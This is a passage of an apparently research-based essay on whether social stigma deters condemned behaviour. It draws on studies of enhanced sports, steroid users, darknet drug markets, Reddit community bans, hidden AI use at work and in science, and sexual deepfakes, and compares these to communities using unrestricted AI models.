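The Enhanced Games, a competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, were an open attempt to remove the stigma. When their founder, Aron D'Souza, announced in May 2025 that the first event would take place in Las Vegas a year later, critics called it a freak show, according to RNZ (2025). In June 2025 World Aquatics, which governs international swimming, adopted a rule that bars from its competitions anyone who takes part in or supports such an event.

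In their promotional material, the organisers also argued that many athletes were already doping in secret. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* describes this claim and adds that, on the available data, most athletes under WADA's rules don't use banned drugs. If the public believed the organisers, people would infer less about an athlete's character from a positive test, as in Rasmusen's society of thieves. Surveys that find a lot of hidden doping can therefore weaken the stigma, though they also support the case for better tests.

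The Games took place on May 24, 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. Only one competitor in 22 events beat a world record (Bangor University, 2026). The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, in a high-tech suit, finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, and won a $1 million bonus. World Aquatics called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts", Muller (2026) reported in *Enhanced Games*, and the time doesn't count as an official record. The sprinter Fred Kerley had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100 metres record would be destroyed, but his own time would have put him last at the Paris Olympics, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reported that three athletes who said they hadn't taken drugs won their events.

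Max Martin, the chief executive, said that the Enhanced Games had "arrived in mainstream culture", according to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026). There is a little evidence that established athletes are interested. Stewart's *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (2026) reports that Armstrong, an American swimmer who competed without drugs, said eight national-team swimmers, including Olympic champions, had asked him how to enter next time. Armstrong is not a neutral source, and the eight may want the prize money without wanting the drugs. But if they do enter, they will be accepting some disgrace and probably exclusion from ordinary competition, which suggests that a well-paid refuge can outweigh both. The disappointing results may deter other athletes more than the disgrace or exclusion does.

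The company behind the Games sells many of the same substances to the public, according to The 42's *Only one word record 'broken' at divisive Enhanced Games event*. The company would profit if taking them became respectable among people who never compete.

### Steroids outside competition

People who take anabolic steroids just to look more muscular usually face no drug tests and have no sporting career to lose. Sagoe and colleagues estimate that 8.7 percent of recreational athletes in studies covering several sports had doped in the past year. In studies of a single sport, some of which covered bodybuilders, the figure was 15.5 percent, with a plausible range of 5.5 to 33.3 percent. Neither estimate differs reliably from those for competitive athletes.

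Many of these users hide the drugs from their doctors, who are best placed to notice harm. Steroids can damage the heart and suppress the body's own testosterone, and a doctor who doesn't know a patient takes them may not check for either. Pope, Kanayama and colleagues (2004), in *Anabolic steroid users' attitudes towards physicians*, interviewed American weightlifters and found that 56 percent of the steroid users had never told any doctor. Forty percent of the users trusted information about steroids from their drug dealers at least as much as information from any doctor they had seen.

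Shame is only one possible reason. Taking steroids without a prescription is illegal in the United States, and the users also thought doctors knew little about steroids, though they rated them highly on general health. A smoker who lies to a doctor usually knows the doctor is right about smoking, but many of these men took advice from drug sellers who they believed knew more than doctors.

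## Illegal online markets: users who find approval elsewhere

Since 2011, drug users have been able to find dealers, advice and sympathetic company on a single website. Darknet markets, also called cryptomarkets, are shopping sites that people can reach only through Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from, and customers pay in Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. A person known to buy or sell heroin may lose a job or a family's trust, but users of these markets are anonymous, and nearly all of them have come for the same thing. The markets are therefore a good test of the last of the five conditions, that people who do something condemned cannot turn to others who approve.

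### A good name among strangers

A buyer can't go to court when a darknet seller takes the money and sends nothing, so the markets rely on escrow and ratings. The market holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived, then pays the seller. Buyers also rate sellers publicly. Sellers who collect bad ratings lose sales, and many leave. A seller with hundreds of good ratings has a lot to lose by cheating, even though no customer knows the seller's real name.

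Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, tested whether ratings are worth money to sellers. They used sales records from Silk Road, the first of these markets, which the FBI closed in October 2013. To make the sales comparable, they included only seven types of drug, from cannabis to heroin, and left out unusual package sizes. Sellers with better rating histories charged higher prices and sold their stock faster than sellers with bad ratings or none.

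Highly rated sellers might get higher prices simply because their drugs are better. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of reputation by studying what happened when one of the two dominant markets unexpectedly disappeared and its sellers had to start again elsewhere with a blank record. Prices fell by up to 9 percent, and both prices and ratings took about three months to recover. A 1 percent better rating raised the price by 1 percent, and sellers whose ratings marked them as reliable earned $1,650 more a week.

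Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of research on online markets in which about 41 percent of the studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. The paper's own data, from 10,465 sales on a later market, Silk Road 3.1, may explain some of the disagreement, because ratings mattered more for street drugs than for prescription drugs, which buyers can recognise from the packaging. Ratings also do little to distinguish sellers. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8 percent of 184,804 reviews on the original Silk Road gave four or five stars.

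A good reputation probably helps sellers stay in business. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (2024) examined eight markets between 2011 and 2023 and found that sellers with better ratings lasted longer on most of them. So reputational sanctions work on people whom the rest of society condemns, but customers apply a different standard. They punish a heroin dealer for late delivery and diluted heroin, never for selling heroin. Sellers on underground forums also offer illicit access to AI models.

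### Drug use as a freedom

Customers' ratings of sellers don't show what drug users think of themselves. For *Constructive activism in the dark web* (2015), Maddox, Barratt and colleagues watched Silk Road and its discussion forums from June 2011 until the site closed. They then interviewed 17 people who had bought drugs there, each for about three hours over encrypted messages.

Most of these buyers saw taking drugs as a personal freedom that was acceptable as long as it harmed nobody else. One compared it to being gay or an atheist, as something people should be able to choose. Another thought the site's founder wanted to show that it was wrong to look down on drug users. These buyers were disputing outsiders' view of what is wrong rather than asking for forgiveness, much as some people who use altered AI models regard refusals as censorship. The buyers didn't agree on everything. One wanted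 governments to legalise and regulate drugs, and another admitted that it was hard to say what counted as harming others.

Away from the site, most of the same people kept quiet about using it, especially with family and at work. One man told about fifteen friends that he was using Silk Road, then regretted it. After a couple of months he pretended to ten of them that he had stopped, and they believed him. He kept buying, and only his five closest friends knew. A researcher who surveyed the other ten would have concluded that social disapproval had worked.

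Stigma did little to change these people's conduct, but it made them less able to persuade others. Because they had to hide their drug use, few could campaign openly against drug laws, and Maddox and colleagues think this is partly why they put their effort into building a permissive world online.

Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how typical this was, since the site had 147,000 active buyer accounts in July 2013, according to the FBI. Maddox and colleagues also recruited through Twitter, Reddit and a darknet forum, which people who had given up drugs out of shame were unlikely to be reading. Not every buyer needed company, either. Four of the 17, including one who summed up his approach as "Buy drugs, log off," only bought drugs and took no part in the community.

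Nobody seems to have compared drug users who have an approving community with similar users who don't. Silk Road gave its users such a community, but it also sold them drugs, and earlier surveys found that buyers liked the quality and convenience. So it is hard to say how much of their continued use came from other people's approval.

### When a market closes

If a refuge from stigma helps people continue a behavior, closing it should make some of them stop. In November 2014 police forces from the United States and 16 European countries ran Operation Onymous, which shut several darknet markets and led to 17 arrests. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five of the largest markets from January 2014 to March 2015. Police closed Cloud-Nine, Hydra and Silk Road 2, but Agora and Evolution stayed open. The table shows how many dealers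 were still selling on those two markets.

| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The first row may overstate the police's success because it counts names. A dealer who reopened under a new name, moved to a smaller market or went back to selling on the street would look the same as one who had quit. Sellers also often leave without police action. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, found that most sellers on the original site disappeared within about three months of arriving. Some of the quarter who stopped selling on the surviving markets would have left anyway.

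Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated sales from the number of reviews. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't touched, and then rose well past their old level. Prices did not go up, and buyers concentrated on fewer dealers, presumably ones they trusted. *From Darknets to Light* found that after the same operation the average seller on two other markets made more sales, at lower prices. Total sales there could still have fallen if enough sellers had left.

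Bitcoin records show migration better, because investigators can often link payments to the same person even after a name change. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traced payments through 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Total trade recovered in nine days on average. The paper estimated how many people would have come back to trade if the market had stayed open, and within five days 85 percent of that number were using another market. About two thirds of those who moved in the first week chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

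Users who didn't move were mostly light users. The median migrant had traded about $3,900 in total, and the median non-migrant about $390. A closure may therefore get rid of the casual customers, just as disapproval of smoking may have worked best on the people least attached to smoking.

Moving to a new market has since become easier. The sellers whom Eschenbaum and Liebert studied lost their ratings when their market vanished, but sellers can now keep their reputation by publishing a message with a cryptographic signature that only the owner of the old account could have produced, which buyers can check. Ratings imported from other markets also help a seller last longer, according to *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that when European police closed Archetyp, a market with over half a million active users, in June 2025,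 its sellers were back on forums within hours. Many went to a market called Abacus, which could not handle the influx and disappeared within weeks, probably with its customers' money.

The same pattern appears outside the drug trade. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of police seizures of websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. That wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, for six weeks at most. The second wave had very little effect on the number of attacks, although forum discussions suggested that the two waves together had made users feel less safe and persuaded some operators to quit.

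Darknet markets seem to be growing. CybersecAsia reports an analytics firm's estimate that they took in nearly $2.6 billion in 2025. The 31 markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied received about $2 billion over eight years, though analytics firms have become better at recognising such payments. Police still pursue these markets. *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026) describes an operation across 14 countries that ended in October 2026 with 354 arrests.

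### Fear of arrest and fear of disgrace

These studies mostly measure the effects of police action on markets, not the effects of stigma. A raid interrupts supply and makes arrest seem more likely, but it doesn't change what people think of drug users. Only nine of the 24 closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied were raids. In 12 others, the operators stole the customers' money. Trade recovered after both, and users chose their next market in the same way. If the state's condemnation had mattered much to these users, raids should have done more lasting damage than thefts.

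Arresting sellers seems to work better than closing sites. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2023) compared Silk Road 2, where a major dealer had been arrested, with Agora and Evolution, where none had. INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* puts the effect at 39 percent fewer transactions for each remaining seller and 56 percent fewer sellers. Some of the sellers who left may have moved to Agora or Evolution, which would make the difference between the sites larger than the drop in total trade.

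An arrest also makes the seller's name public. Other sellers who read about it may fear prison, or they may fear that their parents and neighbours will find out, and sales figures don't show which fear deterred them. Sellers in other countries, whom the American prosecutors couldn't reach, were deterred too, either because they expected their own police to act next or perhaps because they feared exposure. Darknet users are normally hidden from anyone whose disapproval could hurt them, and the police are almost the only people who can identify them publicly.

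Police can also damage the refuge these markets offer by infiltrating them. In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for several weeks before announcing what they had done. Sellers had usually kept their old names when they moved on after ordinary closures, but after Hansa many abandoned their ratings and started again, because a good name that police had been watching was a liability. One buyer told Maddox and colleagues that undercover agents had "really killed the buzz" on Silk Road as it grew.

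Outside pressure can also bring a community closer together. Another buyer remembered "a classic us-against-them scenario" in which members felt like brothers in arms. Braithwaite would expect this of people whom society has cast out, though most interviewees also said they trusted online markets less after the FBI closed Silk Road.

### What the markets refuse to sell

People who reject society's view of drugs don't reject every taboo. Silk Road's guide for sellers forbade stolen goods, counterfeit money, weapons, assassinations and anything related to paedophilia. *Crypto communities as legal orders* describes how the site developed elaborate rules and ways of enforcing them, although its founder had first imagined something like the Wild West. Operators could delete a listing or close a seller's account, and sellers who lost their accounts also lost their ratings.

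These bans follow from the buyers' own defence of drug use, which is that it harms nobody else. By that standard, selling child abuse images or a murder is unacceptable, and anyone who did so would discredit everyone else in the market. Most of the conditions for stigma hold inside the market, where members agree on what is unacceptable, listings are public, and sellers value their reputation and have plenty of other things to sell.

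Even so, the bans did not stop the trade. Child abuse material had its own hidden sites, including Playpen, which had more than 150,000 users when the FBI seized it in 2015. Other darknet markets have sold the weapons and stolen credit cards that Silk Road's rules excluded. Contract killing was easy to ban because there was little real trade to lose. Besa Mafia, the best-known site offering murders, was a scam that took customers' money and never carried out a killing.

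Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, broke his own rule. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors presented messages in which he agreed to pay for the murders of people who threatened the site. Nobody died, and the jury convicted him of other crimes. The site's members could expel a seller for breaking the rules, but they could not see what Ulbricht was doing or punish him for it.

Fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a tiny amount can kill, is a harder case because many customers wanted it. In 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency said that major darknet markets had begun to remove it from sale. The agency thought the operators were worried that overdose deaths would attract police attention. Concern for customers may have played a part, but the same markets kept selling heroin, which also kills people, so fear of the police is more likely to have been the main reason.

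By 2025 the ban on fentanyl was common but not universal, and one large market that allows a product is enough to supply anyone willing to switch sites. Archetyp allowed fentanyl, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, described it as one of the few markets that did. In the operation that ended in October 2026, American authorities seized more than 354 kilograms of fentanyl and fentanyl-laced pills. They also linked two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a single darknet seller.

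Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store* argues that markets free from the constant threat of closure would have a commercial interest in regulating themselves, since customers prefer a safe place to buy. Police pressure gave operators a reason to drop fentanyl, but it may also weaken self-regulation, because an operator who expects the market to last only a year has less reason to protect its name. Half of the closures ElBahrawy and colleagues studied ended in theft, which suggests that many operators were thinking that way.

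People who share altered AI models may condemn some uses, such as making sexual images of children. Their disapproval would matter to users who don't care what the general public thinks. But these enthusiasts would condemn only the uses they find disgusting, and a user they expelled would still have the model.

### Communities that websites expelled

Most people who want company for a condemned habit or opinion can find it on ordinary websites without Tor, though those sites sometimes ban them. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several of its communities for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and another that was openly racist. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what members of those two communities did next. More of them than expected stopped using their accounts. Those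 who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent, and the communities they moved to within Reddit did not become more hateful.

We would expect this if people behave differently when they lose an approving audience. But the remaining members also faced moderators who could delete their posts, so the study can't show whether they cared about other users' opinions. It also couldn't follow the people who left Reddit, who may have been just as hateful elsewhere.

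In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) tracked two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. r/The_Donald consisted of supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels of men who resent women because they can't find a partner. After the move, both had fewer posts, active members and newcomers. Signs of hostility and radicalisation increased in the language of r/The_Donald's members, but there was no comparable rise in r/Incels.

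A group can look more extreme after a move even if nobody in it changes. Suppose a community has 1,000 members who each post once a week. Half the posts from its 100 committed members are hostile, as are 5 percent of the posts from its 900 casual members. That makes 95 hostile posts a week, or 9.5 percent of the total. If 80 committed and 100 casual members move to a new site, it will have 45 hostile posts a week, or 25 percent, so the share more than doubles while the number falls by about half. These figures are invented, and some members may also encourage each other's hostility once the moderates have gone. Whether such a move does more good than harm depends on what worries us. The number of hostile posts matters for insults that strangers have to read, but the mood among the members on the new site matters more for violence by a handful of people.

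Two cases aren't enough to say why one group became more extreme and the other didn't. It is easier to see why both shrank while the drug markets recovered within days. Reddit gave these groups an audience and a steady supply of curious newcomers, and a separate website has neither. When a drug market closes, its customers still want drugs, and its sellers can take their goods and ratings to another market. Unrestricted AI models are more like the drugs, since a model that one site removes can reappear on another, and people who have already downloaded it don't need to find it again. A community that shares such models would probably lose newcomers if a large website expelled it, but keep most of its regulars.

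Reddit also closed r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum where people discussed the drug markets in public. According to *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion*, this and the police closure of a news site hampered the flow of information about the markets. Yet the share of Global Drug Survey respondents who bought drugs on the darknet rose from 4.7 percent in 2014 to 15 percent in 2020. The survey relies on volunteers, so the true share of drug users who do so is probably lower. Many of the forum's regulars moved to Dread, a similar forum that runs on Tor and that no company can close. When Archetyp went offline in 2025, its users went first to Dread, which soon filled with advice on avoiding identification.

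## How people already punish and hide AI use

Disapproval of AI use is new, so researchers can measure it while people are still deciding what is acceptable. Nearly all of their studies are about chatbots with safeguards in place, used for schoolwork, office work or scientific writing. Even for these uses, many people think less of someone who uses AI, and many users keep quiet about it.

### Paying to punish a stranger

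Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users, rather than only condemn them in a survey. They first paid 143 British people to count emojis in five crowded pictures, such as the frogs in a grid that also contained broccoli. Each correct count earned 20p on top of a fixed fee. Nearly all of these workers could press a button to see a correct answer from Google's Gemini. Some knew that other people would see how often they had pressed it. Others reported the number themselves, and other people would see only the number they reported.

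A broadly representative sample of 491 British adults acted as judges, deciding whether to reduce the bonuses of workers who had earned the full £1 by getting all five answers right. Each judge had 40p, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p of a worker's bonus. Judges kept whatever they didn't spend and gained nothing by spending it.

| Tasks done with AI | Bonus destroyed when judges saw the true number | Bonus destroyed when workers reported the number |
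|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges also destroyed 9.8 percent of the bonus of workers who'd had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was spite. Beyond that baseline, destruction rose steadily with AI use. Judges varied widely, and at least half destroyed no more than a fifth of the bonus even when a worker had used AI for everything. Judges who often used language models themselves increased the punishment less as workers' AI use rose.

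Given these results, a heavy user has little reason to be honest. A worker who admitted using AI on all five tasks lost about 32p, while one who claimed to have used none lost less than 12p. Judges distrusted claims of no use, but their suspicion cost the worker less than 2p, whether or not the claim was true.

If people sometimes discovered a lie and then took 36p from the liar, as they would from any other full user, lying would still cost less than honesty unless they discovered about six lies in seven. If they took twice as much from the liar, honesty would cost less once they discovered slightly more than one lie in three. Few people who use a chatbot at home face a risk of discovery that high.

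In real life, people can also say nothing about whether they used AI, an option the experiment didn't offer. Silence probably attracts less suspicion than a flat denial, so the incentive to be honest may be even weaker outside the laboratory. On the other hand, the task may have encouraged punishment, because workers who pressed a button for the answer to a counting puzzle were paid for almost no work. People may be more forgiving when a chatbot helps with a difficult report.

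### What people assume about AI users

The more a worker had used AI, the lazier and less competent people judged them to be. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people made the same assumptions about employees who used AI, across four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

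People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used an ordinary tool. They were also less willing to tell anyone about it. When 1,215 other people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, they did rate the AI users as the laziest and least competent, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

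The penalty varied with the person judging and the kind of work. In a hiring experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers whose pay depended on the candidate they chose. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In another experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

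In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a common choice reveals little about the person who makes it. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues who perform better with AI, similarly argues that AI use will become a weaker clue to character as the tools become standard. The disapproval that researchers measured in 2025 may already be fading in offices where nearly everyone uses a chatbot. The evaluators in Reif's experiments also didn't know the workers they judged, and she thinks the effect could be weaker among colleagues who know each other's work.

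*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers all saw the same code, but those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Disclosing AI use also reduces trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording it didn't prevent the loss.

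In these experiments, even people who used AI frequently trusted other AI users less, which is hard to reconcile with the hiring result. The two results may reflect different judgments, since a manager can expect an AI user to do a job well and still wonder how much of the work is the user's own.

Schilke and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that people caught using AI lose even more trust than people who disclose it. To keep others' trust, people are therefore better off disclosing their AI use if they expect to be found out and staying silent otherwise. However, disclosure may not always reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that some ways of disclosing AI use in news articles did not lower readers' trust.

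### What changes when somebody is watching

The experiments above measure what observers think and do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether fear of being judged changes what workers do. Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

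Workers adopted the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when they could do so privately, but in 26.2 percent when their evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when they were observed, because they turned down good advice.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the visibility condition, since Almog changed only what the evaluator could see. It also suggests the effect on AI use is modest, although his design gave workers little reason to worry about their image. They all knew the evaluator had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same task, with the same AI. In another version, Almog also told workers he had assured the evaluator of their good records, and they avoided the AI just as much.

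The workers worried most that using AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgment. When Almog offered to highlight one of their qualities in public feedback, the share who chose confidence more than doubled if the feedback would also mention their AI use. They had reason to worry, as Almog found when he later rehired some of them to rate other workers. These raters penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy.

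### Hiding it at work and at university

Most workers can hide their AI use by not mentioning it. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School reports that 58 percent of the workers surveyed used AI intentionally at work and that almost half of those users admitted to using it inappropriately. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57 percent worldwide had not been open about their use.

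"Not open" ranges from lying to a manager to not mentioning that a chatbot tidied up an email, so the figure doesn't show how many people were ashamed. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,000 workers in a range of jobs about AI, and 69 percent brought up social stigma, according to Innovative Human Capital. But Anthropic sells AI models, and people who agree to be interviewed by a chatbot are not very representative of the workforce.

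Technology firms' surveys of unapproved AI tools tend to make the problem look large. In one by the software company PagerDuty, 66 percent of office workers had used AI tools they believed their employer didn't permit, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. In another by the security news site Cybernews, described by MarketingProfs, 59 percent of 1,003 American workers used unapproved tools, and 57 percent said their direct manager knew and supported it. The exact percentages may not mean much, but a manager's support would explain why company bans have so little moral force.

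Interviews show people hide AI use for different reasons. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one worker kept quiet around older colleagues who would have told her to look in books instead. Another said everyone used AI but wouldn't say so while the company's rules were still in draft. Her caution about future rules had little to do with disgrace.

Some workers have too much to lose by not using AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of software professionals who are blind or have low vision. Of eight whose employers banned generative AI, five used it secretly, some on their own laptops. Participants said they would be slower without it.

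*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) argues that freelancers have a particular motive to hide AI use from clients because they need good public reviews to get more work. This suggests that disapproval may not work best on people who depend on their reputation, since caring more about others' regard makes both abstaining and hiding more attractive. When use is hard to see, a licensed therapist might respond to the stigma on unrestricted models by hiding their use more carefully than a hobbyist would, and be no more likely to stop.

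Students are also selective about whom they tell. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs when a professor came near. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly.

Hiding AI use makes surveys of students unreliable. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. The students reported much more use by their peers, a gap that KQED, an American public broadcaster, puts at 30 percentage points. Kale thinks shame leads students to understate their own use. They may also overestimate their peers' use, as other students overestimated their peers' approval of drinking, and the survey can't separate the two effects. A question about unrestricted models would probably get even less honest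 answers.

### What scientists leave out of their papers

Scientific papers allow a better comparison, because the text itself contains evidence of AI use. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, certain words suddenly became more common. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found "underscore" in engineering abstracts 24 times as often as its earlier trend predicted. Researchers can use such counts to estimate AI use across thousands of papers, but not to tell whether a particular author used it. Other researchers run papers through commercial detectors, which make mistakes. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the detector flagged as many as 2.2 percent of the articles that the medical journal JAMA Network Open published in some months before ChatGPT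 existed.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares signs of AI use with authors' disclosures across many fields. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) examines manuscripts sent to ten cancer journals. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites *Nature*'s figure for disclosure at the same publisher. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) counts disclosures at two computer science conferences.

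| Papers | Signs of AI use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu: 75,172 papers published since 2023 | About 40 papers for each one that disclosed, in early 2025 | 0.1% of all papers |
| Wolfrath and colleagues: 7,251 medical articles, 2022 to March 2025 | 2.7% of articles | 3.1% of the flagged articles |
| Evanko and Di Natale: cancer research manuscripts, 2024 | 23% of abstracts | Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use (Price) |
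| Cokyasar: engineering articles, 2025 | Words typical of AI at twice the expected rate | 3.7% of all articles |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi: papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference | Not measured | 64% of submissions |

The wide range in the last column has less to do with shame than with whether authors are asked about their AI use. Elsevier, a large publisher, asks authors for a separate declaration about generative AI, and four in five of the disclosures that Cokyasar found were in its journals. The much lower figure from He and Bu came mostly from papers that are free to download, which probably left out many of Elsevier's. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference with a disclosure policy, most authors said they had used AI, but they also work in a field where few colleagues would be shocked by it.

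Many authors who don't disclose AI use may not think they are hiding anything. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers, whose reasons for not disclosing included that they considered their use appropriate and that it had become normal. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's own survey of 109 computer scientists, respondents thought disclosure was rarely necessary for improving readability and more necessary for proposing hypotheses. Still, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found evidence that some authors try to conceal their use.

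Rules did little to reduce AI use. He and Bu found that about 70 percent of 5,114 journals had AI policies, nearly all of which allowed AI and required disclosure. Use grew equally fast at journals with and without a policy, though some of the policies may have been too recent to have an effect. The cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI for peer review. The number of reviews that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023 but then rose again, and by 2024 flagged reviews made up 4.8 percent of the total. Reviewers write alone and usually anonymously, so they had little reason besides conscience to follow the ban.

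### From laziness to danger

The people in these studies who disapproved of AI users mostly saw them as lazy, incompetent or dishonest. Someone who objects to an unrestricted model is more likely to be afraid of what its user might do. No published experiment seems to have measured that fear, so nobody knows whether it is stronger than the disapproval found in these studies.

There are reasons to expect the stigma against using unsafe models to be stronger than the stigma against ordinary AI use. A good report can persuade a manager that an AI user wasn't lazy, but it won't reassure someone who fears that the user might poison people. Familiarity with chatbots softened some of the judgments above, but it might not soften judgments about a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. On the other hand, the British judges were punishing people who had collected money for work they hadn't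 done, whereas a novelist who runs an altered model at home takes nothing from anybody. The label "unrestricted" may also mean little to people who don't already think such models are dangerous, judging by the experiment on attitudes to a former mental patient that Link and Phelan describe.

These studies also measure something much milder than stigma. Destroying 36p of a stranger's earnings once does not exclude that person from anything. None of the experiments followed AI users long enough to see whether they lost friends or jobs.

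The findings on concealment probably apply to unrestricted models better than the findings on punishment do. If mild disapproval makes a student switch tabs, stronger disapproval should lead to at least as much hiding, and a model that runs offline on a private laptop is easier to hide.

### Sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is the most widely condemned use of AI. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered such images harmful, even though many knew little about them. About 2.2 percent said they had been victims, and 1.8 percent admitted to victimizing someone else.

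Not everyone condemns sexual deepfakes made without consent. In *Violation of my body*, a survey of 315 Americans by Brigham and colleagues (2024), respondents strongly opposed making these images and opposed sharing them even more, but some were more tolerant of people who look for them. In a survey of about 1,700 people that British police commissioned and the consultancy Crest Advisory published in 2025, 13 percent saw nothing wrong with making and sharing them, and another 12 percent were neutral.

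Ignorance of the law does not explain well why people make sexual deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues found that people admitted to making them both in countries with specific laws against them and in countries without. In South Korea, where deepfakes of schoolgirls caused a national scandal in 2024, the education ministry surveyed more than 2,000 pupils at the end of that year. Nearly nine in ten regarded such images as a crime, and just over half thought that pupils made them as a prank. Most of those surveyed had not made such images, and the few pupils who do may know or care less about the law.

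Ease of access explains more. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Although 84 percent recognised that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 2 percent admitted to making them. About 70 percent of the makers had got an app from their phone's app store, and a similar share had learned about the tools on social media. These shares are rough because they describe only about two dozen people, but they suggest that making a deepfake no longer requires technical skill or contact with a disreputable community.

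Access can explain why the number of deepfakes has grown, but not who makes them, because almost everyone with a phone has the same access and few people use it to make deepfakes. What a maker's friends think may matter more than what the public thinks. In interviews for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025), some Australian makers described other men praising how realistic their images were. Public disapproval can do little to deter a boy whose friends are impressed, as long as nobody else finds out.

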